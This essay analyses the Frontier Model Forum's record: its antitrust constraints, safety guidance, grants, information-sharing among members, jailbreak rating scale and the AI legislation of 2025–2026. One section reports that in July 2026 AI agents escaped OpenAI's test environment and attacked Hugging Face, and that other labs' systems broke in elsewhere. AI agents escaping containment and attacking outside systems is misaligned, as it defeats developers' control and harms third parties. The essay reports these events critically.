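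This uncertainty is a good reason to have a formal body. If two engineers from rival companies discuss a flaw over the phone, they may stray into launch dates, and their companies' lawyers can't easily show afterwards that they didn't. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. A joint body can write down in advance what its members may discuss and keep a lawyer involved. The Forum's agreement was signed 20 months after the launch, and its members' lawyers helped define the agreement's scope.

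In September 2026 the companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The same day Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind a waiver.

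Two days after Ferguson spoke, Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said that no AI company had asked to meet with his office, but that any that asked would get a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). His department was considering whether to update the 2014 statement. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

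Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were probably talking about different things. The Forum's members have shared threat information since 2025 without a waiver, so the law evidently permits some of it. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reached a similar view and added that an existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagreed. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law protects restraints that serve such a purpose.

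The companies' fear of being sued is reasonable. Six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow development (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). The complaint relied on the executives' public statements. Guidance from federal agencies might influence a court but would not bind private plaintiffs.

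A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced with two House members in July 2026 would do more by protecting companies that share information on listed dangers, or coordinate a delay in developing or releasing a model because of one. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to deal with the danger, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its writers had advised the sponsors. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg cited one unnamed person in reporting that Congress had folded the bill into an annual defence bill.

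The requirement to prove good faith addresses part of Ferguson's objection, since a company that used a delay to keep out competitors would lose its protection. But good faith could be difficult to prove, because a pause that prevents a disaster may look the same, while it lasts, as one that preserves a company's lead.

### Guidance that anyone can read

How far the Forum's record supports its defenders depends on who can use each piece of work, what the members gave up to do it, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the members would have done it anyway.

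Between October 2023 and July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Their subjects include how to measure the computing used in training, how to test models for biological risk, how to secure AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how outside assessors should work. Anyone can read them, including a startup that could not afford its own biosafety team. One brief sorts the results of biological tests into those developers should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves. Regulators who want companies to publish more would have to address the same problem, because a detailed report on a model's abilities may help someone misuse it.

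Programmes took about three-fifths of the Forum's spending in the 2025 fiscal year. Its revenue was $3 million, so unless it drew on savings, it spent less than $2 million on programmes, not counting members' staff time. The low cost is no objection if the guidance is good, but it means the guidance is weak evidence of how much members are willing to give up for safety.

Several briefs describe what members were already doing. The 2024 brief on security set out how firms were approaching it, and the 2025 brief on biological thresholds reported an emerging consensus among them. Writing down common practice helps newcomers and gives critics something specific to attack. It doesn't show that any member became safer, and the annual report names no member that changed its practice because of a brief. Outsiders can check the text of the guidance but, in most cases, not whether the companies follow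 it. A researcher could learn more by comparing members' safety frameworks before and after a brief to see whether a company with weaker definitions adopted stronger ones.

By late November 2026 the Forum had also produced a scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that unlock what a model's safeguards are meant to block. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says that it combines scores for four things:

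- how much capability a jailbreak adds for an attacker;
- how wide a range of tasks it covers;
- how easily an attacker can put it to use;
- how easily someone else could discover it.

A trick that reliably produces working attack code would presumably score much higher than one that makes a model recite a textbook account of computer viruses.

The members could not have achieved this separately, because six private scales would not let anyone compare jailbreaks across companies. The scale is public, and outsiders had until 21 December to comment. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The scale could fail this test, and outside security researchers could see whether it was failing if they took part.

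Members had a commercial reason to want the scale too. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days because of concern about their cyber capabilities. Industry and government had not then agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to raise an alarm. A source told Axios that a common framework might have averted the controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). A company that wants to avoid such controls would prefer a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so it would help to check whether outside assessors rate them as more severe than members do.

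### The AI Safety Fund

Members have jointly funded research mainly through the AI Safety Fund. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11, so the average grant was about $400,000. The Forum chose the second group from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those recipients included Apollo Research, for work on detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and the University of Illinois, for work on the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers.

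The best example for the defenders is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio with support from the fund. Its 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. A model that does well could speed up vaccine research or help a person trying to make a dangerous virus. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the questions, so a university could test a new model and publish a result that the model's developer did not like. An equally good private test would be less useful to everyone outside the company that owned it.

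Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on the misuse of bacteria. When the Forum described that work in late 2025, the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The review is a sensible precaution, but it delays any outside check.

The sums are very small for the donors. The annual report does not give each donor's share of the $12 million, but even if the four founding companies had paid all of it equally, each would have given a one-time $3 million, or 0.6% of the cost of a single $500 million model. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, booked about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI, according to AI Central, more than 2,000 times the whole fund. In its second round, the fund rejected roughly nine proposals for each one it accepted. Some of those were probably weak, but it is hard to believe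 that the companies had no other good projects to support.

The fund may also be ending. At most $2.8 million remained after the two rounds, and probably less, since the Forum's director wrote in December 2025 that more than $10 million had already been allocated. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the rest will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The Forum's list of announcements up to September 2026 contains nothing about new money.

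The fund's independence has weakened as well. The Meridian Institute, which originally ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, whose board the companies appoint, took over and now decides who gets the money. The announcement of the second round describes a rigorous review but does not name the reviewers. Naming them, or letting the philanthropies choose some of them, would take almost no effort.

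Even without the fund, the companies had reason to pay for tests of their own models, but they had much less reason to pay for tests that competitors and regulators could use for free. The fund therefore fits the defenders' economic argument better than anything else the Forum has done, though it is far smaller than that argument would justify.

### Warnings between members

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use the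 information, including improving safeguards and testing models, all limited to safety and security. A company may not use a rival's report to make its own product more attractive in other ways.

These limits closely follow the economics, since they are meant to restrict the exchange to knowledge that helps a rival without drawing customers from the company that shares it. They can't do this perfectly, because an engineer who has read a rival's report on a flaw will still know about it when working on the next commercial model.

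The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The brief three months later said that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives figures or describes a specific case.

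Outsiders therefore have to take the Forum's information-sharing on trust. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish how many reports members exchanged, how many days affected companies took to fix a flaw, and whether every member contributed or some only received. Without these figures, readers of its progress reports can't tell whether members share a lot of information or almost none.

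Some sharing would have happened without the agreement. Before it existed, Anthropic had published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI had published threat reports, and the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies to them. The agreement adds findings that a company would share with five rivals but not publish, which may well include the most dangerous ones. A member that discovers a flaw affecting a competitor has some reason to stay silent. It has more reason to speak if it expects similar warnings in return, and regular exchange through one body makes that expectation easier to sustain.

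Only members have received these warnings so far, which leaves out SpaceXAI and, as Just Security points out, every startup. The founders had promised a channel that included governments, but by May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with them. It also plans to test sharing with other frontier developers.

The brief on incidents says more about what the Forum wants from governments. It distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, which is usually a legal duty to notify an authority after something has gone wrong. It warns that broad definitions of an incident would leave officials with too many trivial reports, and argues that deadlines should allow time for analysis and that joining a sharing scheme should not create a duty to report. Two days later, the Forum presented slides with the same title at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards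 agency. They state that the Forum is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The warning about triggering a duty to report is reasonable, because a company that had to report to a regulator everything it told its rivals would tell them less. But under the exemption, if a member discovered a serious danger that fell just short of the legal definition of an incident, six companies might know about it while the government did not. A law could reduce that risk by letting companies share information freely with each other while requiring each to report serious dangers in its own systems, whether or not it had told the others.

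### Rivals that copy members' models

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one whose owner has forbidden it. According to Claw Times, which relayed the report without a byline, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The Forum had published a brief on the subject in February.

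US authorities estimate that American laboratories lose billions of dollars a year when others copy their models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Copying is also a safety problem, because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and nobody can recall it if its weights are released. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped shrink that lead to four to six months, Just Security reported.

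Commercial and safety motives could produce the same cooperation, but they imply different targets. A company concerned about revenue would go after anyone who copied its model, including a careful developer with good safeguards, while one concerned about safety would go after copies that could do serious harm. Bloomberg described the target as attempts that violate the companies' terms of service, which is the commercial criterion, although the two groups of copyists may overlap heavily in practice.

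The cooperation also seems to have been more modest than the headlines suggested. Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, which concerned detection. Just Security, which wants Congress to change the law, went further, writing that American companies were not working together to stop the copying. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on the distillation effort in April but said that his office monitored information-sharing in AI.

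Distillation is one of the few topics on which the press, rather than the Forum, revealed what members were sharing. Distillation threatens members' income, so this might mean that they share most readily when money is at stake, or only that journalists are more interested in a commercial fight with China than in jailbreaks.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 some 1,200 AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most were running an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their systems, so four of the Forum's six members had allowed their systems to attack outsiders. This is close to the kind of danger the Forum exists to prevent.

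The Forum has no documented part in any of this. No title in its list of publications up to September refers to the break-ins. It issued a brief on the security of AI agents on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Forum's May brief leaves incident response mainly to the company concerned, with help from lawyers, outside specialists and, in serious cases, the government, and gives the Forum no role.

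The information-sharing agreement applied on paper, since it lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern. Members may have warned each other in private. If they did, a warning from OpenAI might have led the other companies to search their own records and find break-ins they had missed, and the run of disclosures would suggest that sharing worked. If they didn't, each company had to discover the problem on its own. The public evidence fits either account. Either way, Hugging Face was not a member and had no right to a warning under the agreement.

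That summer, three of the Forum's founders began to discuss a response to the dangers among themselves, and they went on to plan a separate standards body. This suggests that they did not see the Forum as the place to make demanding commitments, though not necessarily that they had lost confidence in it. One reason may be that Meta and the other members would have had to agree.

### What critics make of the same record

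Critics give most weight to what the Forum does not do. It sets no binding standards, audits no member and has announced no sanction against one. It has published a technical report on third-party assessments, but its publications list includes no assessment of a member. On this reading, the Forum has spent three years describing good practice for companies that were free to ignore it, and the companies let it do so because it put almost no burden on them.

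Some critics worry that companies will treat agreed practice as a maximum. European carmakers worked together legitimately on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. Six AI companies could make the same kind of bargain without writing it down. If a brief describes a test as common practice, a member may see no reason to spend more on a more demanding one. There is no evidence that this has happened at the Forum, but its confidential meetings would make it hard to detect.

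AI Central instead fears that safety thresholds could keep out competitors, because a company that helps set a threshold influences whether a rival's model passes it. This objection, like the similar one to the planned Standards Authority, has little force unless a law or a large customer adopts the threshold.

Defenders can fairly reply to the Forum's critics that antitrust law makes it risky to punish a member for releasing a model too early, because the members would in effect be agreeing on when to release their products. But this doesn't explain the absence of audits. Mondaq's summary of the views of American enforcers suggests that existing law permits joint testing, as long as companies continue to make their own commercial decisions. The Forum could hire an outside auditor to check whether each member follows its own published safety framework, and publish six separate results, leaving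 each company free to release whatever it liked.

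## What the companies asked of lawmakers, and which laws passed

In spring 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring large AI developers to hire independent auditors, which the Forum has never asked its members to do. OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, supported the bill. A company that joined a safety body to head off regulation would not be expected to do so, but a year earlier OpenAI had asked the federal government to override state AI laws. A fair test therefore has to follow the companies' requests over time and examine them separately from the Forum's.

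### What the Forum asks for

The Forum writes mainly to federal agencies that issue voluntary guidance. In *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), it commended the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body for AI, for draft advice on preventing the misuse of models. Later that year, it answered the institute's questions about AI for chemistry and biology in *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024). In March 2025, the Forum replied to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. *FMF Response* (2025) asked for research on measuring AI systems, closer work with foreign testing bodies, and "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts". It mentioned no bill or state law.

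Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he promised to "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and cited the Forum's policy against lobbying. He named no bill, although Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their Great American AI Act that month.

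He did advise the subcommittee, though, to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of "standing up new institutions from scratch". He asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. He also said that no effort to secure American infrastructure would work without action against distillation, the copying of members' models. All of this would help the members, and much of it would probably help security too.

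Meserole also argued that the new cyber capabilities should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a software-engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored about 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93%. He concluded that officials needed better information. A legislator might instead conclude that a predictable trend doesn't call for an emergency law.

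The Forum avoids particular bills, but it has preferences about the kind of rules lawmakers adopt. It asks for research, guidance, standards and voluntary tests. It comes closest to opposing a rule in its May 2026 brief on incidents, where it warned against broad definitions of what companies must report. A legislator who took advice only from the Forum would fund a lot of testing but require very little of developers.

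### Brussels, Sacramento and the turn of 2025

The members have never had a common position on legislation for the Forum to express. Documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission showed that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments went further, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for such models in place of binding duties. Critics had feared the Forum was meant to bring about something much like this, but the companies that stood to gain most were European start-ups such as Mistral, which is not a member. The negotiators kept binding duties in the Act.

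In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate the subject instead. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September. The Forum could hardly have campaigned for or against the bill without offending one of the companies that fund it.

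Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) describes how the leading companies stopped "begging for regulation" after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and talked about growth and beating China. In March, OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws, at a time when 741 state AI bills were pending, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI wanted to replace them with a voluntary framework that would set no rules and would give companies a single "front door" to the government. This is the clearest example of a Forum member trying to replace law with voluntary action, but OpenAI made the request in its own name, and the Forum's submission to the same consultation contained nothing like it.

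Republicans in Congress then tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to back the freeze, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

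That summer California was working on a milder successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed. SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but did not require audits. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) recommended that California avoid duplicating the EU's code of practice, which the company intended to sign, and the testing it had agreed to do with the federal government. On its website OpenAI warned of "a patchwork of state rules" and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under such a system. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, saying it would formalise what leading developers already did. Newsom signed it that month. A year later OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported.

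### Money, and the members who dissent

The Forum's abstention from lobbying looks minor next to its members' own lobbying. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying on all subjects, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. The Forum spent at most $2,000 on lobbying in its first year.

Some Forum members also belong to associations that do lobby. Amazon, Google and Meta are members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast reports a CCIA estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. These companies don't need the Forum to argue against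 state laws, because they already fund an association that does.

Election spending shows how far apart the members are. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give the money to candidates. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), super PACs backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily in support of a national framework that would override state rules. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

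Meta has been the most consistent opponent of binding rules. It opposed SB 1047, was the only one of the Forum's six members to refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, and has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Mark Zuckerberg was among those who spoke to Trump before he abandoned an executive order on AI in May 2026. Meta has nevertheless met the Forum's admission conditions and appoints a director to its board. If the Forum needs near consensus before it speaks about a law, Meta alone could keep it silent. That would explain the Forum's policy against lobbying at least as well as principle does, though the policy was already in place by September 2024, according to an archived copy of the Forum's About page.

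### What the federal drafts would require

Three texts dominated the federal debate in 2026: the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the FRONTIER Act, and a bill proposed by Anthropic. Rep. Lori Trahan's office released the sponsors' summaries of the first two, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* and *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts described the third in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

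| | Great American AI Act (draft, June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (autumn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | As Anthropic proposed in June: developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
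| What would be binding | A published safety framework, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection | Reports on models and incidents for all; a framework and annual audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for the largest | Tests, safety plans, public reports, incident reports, regular outside evaluation, whistleblower protection |
| Who could stop a model | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked |
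| State law | Override of laws aimed at AI development, for three years | Permanent override of new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Override of some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that trained one model above the computing threshold would therefore have to publish a report on it and notify the government of serious incidents, but would not need an auditor. The heaviest costs would fall on the richest companies, most of which belong to the Forum, so the bill would be a poor way to raise rivals' costs.

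The revenue condition leaves a gap. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, spends it all on a very capable model and sells nothing. It would fall in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act and outside the main duties of the Great American AI Act, because both have a revenue condition. Anthropic's June criteria would cover the laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because a company can meet them through either revenue or spending. Anthropic's proposal was stricter on this point than the bills before Congress, though it would also have covered a competitor that had yet to earn anything.

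Anthropic proposed weaker government powers to stop a dangerous model than the FRONTIER Act would provide. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by provisional order for up to 45 days, without warning if the danger left no time for one, and the developer could contest the order afterwards. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the department would first have to persuade a judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an official with a grudge, which Anthropic had some reason to fear after the export controls on its models that year. But if a model had already escaped its developer's control, the extra days needed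 to go to court might matter a great deal.

Both bills allow fines of up to $1 million a day for routine breaches, which is less than 1% of daily revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. Disobeying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring a fine of $10 million a day, about 7% of that revenue, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

The Great American AI Act would license auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas the auditors Illinois requires check only whether a company follows its own plan. Transformer thought this was the best part of the draft, but noted that the text did not yet require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation preferred this approach to writing technical standards into law, because auditors can keep up as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act kept the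 auditors and dropped the whistleblower section.

#### How much state law would go

The two bills override state law in different ways. The Great American AI Act's override was temporary but covered any state law aimed specifically at AI development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that existing state safety laws would survive, but this is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' summary. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators signed a letter against the draft in June. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said of the draft's time limit that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption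 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws permanently, but in a narrower field. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets and says it would preserve general laws, rules for those who use AI, and protections for children. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it "the strongest federal proposal to date", Capitol Releases reported, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements and the licensing rules for auditors, and they often miss such deadlines. If the override took effect first, a developer could spend half a year or more under neither system.

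On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced the override of state laws with a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The outline also adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The July bill was still in committee and would lapse when the Congress ended in January unless enacted by then.

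Executives have a fair argument for a single national law. On the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, which apply to only a handful of companies that can afford lawyers for every state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied on the same panel that Congress could match the strongest state protections, giving companies a single standard without weakening any state's protections.

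### OpenAI and Anthropic ask for binding rules

OpenAI changed its position during 2026. In June it published a federal blueprint that, as the Institute for Security and Technology summarised it, would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, uses the term "reverse federalism" for this approach, in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts them. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, the company was lobbying for state safety laws that the industry could accept. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised that it endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois.

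On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, with exemptions for start-ups and researchers. He also endorsed four more California bills, on safety assessors, auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it was reconsidering because of the recent jump in capabilities.

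There are less flattering explanations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and legislators were already writing rules. Stan argued that the company's positions are consistent if its constant aim is to control how the rules are written. This fits the campaign for override, the state laws and the federal blueprint equally well, but that is also a weakness, because it is hard to think of a request from OpenAI that it would not fit. Compulsory audits are the best evidence against a purely self-serving explanation, because they cost OpenAI money and reduce its secrecy, while the law exempts its small competitors.

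Lehane also promised to build industry standards "with or without government support", and said they would complement a federal law, not replace it. Six days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI's chief executive would not wait for Congress before slowing development. Legislators could treat such statements as a reason to act, since the company itself says that voluntary measures are not enough, or as permission to wait.

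Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws. But in his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for a federal law that would mainly set minimum standards, which states could exceed. The backlash against the draft, the Democratic victory and Trahan's outline all came between the two. The critics may have persuaded him, or he may have seen that overriding state laws was no longer politically possible, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

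Altman and Brockman's essay appeared the same day, and Grande (2026) noted that both companies' leaders cited their recent voluntary pauses while calling for tighter guardrails. Their request for a law contrasts with the model that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett built, in which firms restrain themselves so that the public won't bother to campaign for one.

The model may still apply to the stricter laws under discussion by late November, when the choice was no longer between a mild law and no law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by Newsom had proposed letting California cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and that the governor-elect promised to work on the proposals from January. Some members of Congress wanted to ban recursive self-improvement outright. Amodei's compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days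 between generations of models would be severe by the standards of 2025, but much milder than a ban. A company would have good reason to propose the wait if it feared a ban, or if it simply thought the wait was the right policy.

### What became law

Congress had passed no law on frontier safety by the start of December 2026. Other legislatures had.

| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Main duties on frontier developers |
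|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | In force from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Legislature passed it in spring 2026 | Similar duties plus independent audits |
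| Australia | Announced on 10 November 2026; no draft law yet | Proposed: security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, published frameworks |

Australia's plan followed an accident in which OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. On the day it announced the plan, the government published a review of the accident and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), but the government has not yet said which companies would be covered or when.

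Legislators borrowed heavily from what companies were already doing, most clearly in the case of safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such documents before any statute mentioned them, and the Forum requires its members to publish guidelines of the same kind. SB 53 made the practice compulsory and requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". According to a summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have large developers "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework that draws on widely accepted "industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". A member could show an auditor a Forum brief as evidence of what the industry accepts, though nothing in the summary would require the auditor to agree.

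The Forum's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, does not appear in these laws. The Forum compares a model's performance with that of models already in wide use, whereas SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Utah's failed bill count the operations used in training and set the threshold at 10²⁶. Under the FRONTIER Act, an inefficient developer could cross the threshold with a mediocre model while a more efficient one stayed below it with an excellent model. Legislators accept this because a fixed number is easier to enforce than a ranking. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶, so the statutes seem to have copied the figure from government and then from one another. Their definitions of catastrophe seem to have been copied too. California's law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's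 draft use nearly the same figures.

When a law enforces a company's own framework, specific commitments expose the company to fines, so its lawyers will recommend vague ones. For example, one developer might write that it will stop training if a model passes a certain biological test, and another that it will "consider further safeguards". If both models pass and both companies carry on, only the first has broken the law. The FRONTIER Act is meant to correct this incentive to be vague with federal minimum requirements and, for the largest developers, an assessor who judges whether the framework is good enough. California's law has no such assessor.

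This is the strongest evidence for the view that voluntary work shapes law in the members' favour, because a statute that compels existing practice requires little change from them. It would also be expected if the practice was sensible and legislators had no better model. The audits help distinguish between these explanations, because Illinois required them although the members had not adopted them jointly, and at least one member supported the bill.

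### Did the Forum's work follow the threat of law?

If the Forum exists to head off regulation, its members should lose interest when regulation becomes unlikely. A rough test of this began on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers to report large training runs and safety tests to the government. Federal pressure on AI companies then fell for over a year.

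| Period | US federal pressure | State and EU pressure | Dated work by the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to January 2025 | High | AI Act agreed; SB 1047 passed and vetoed | Founding; first briefs, including one on security; comments to agencies |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | Low; the White House opposed state laws | EU code of practice; SB 53; RAISE Act | Information-sharing agreement; brief on biological thresholds; $5.2 million in grants; brief on distillation |
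| May to November 2026 | Rising again | SB 315; California's report; Australia's plan | Briefs on incidents and AI agents; House testimony; jailbreak rating scale |

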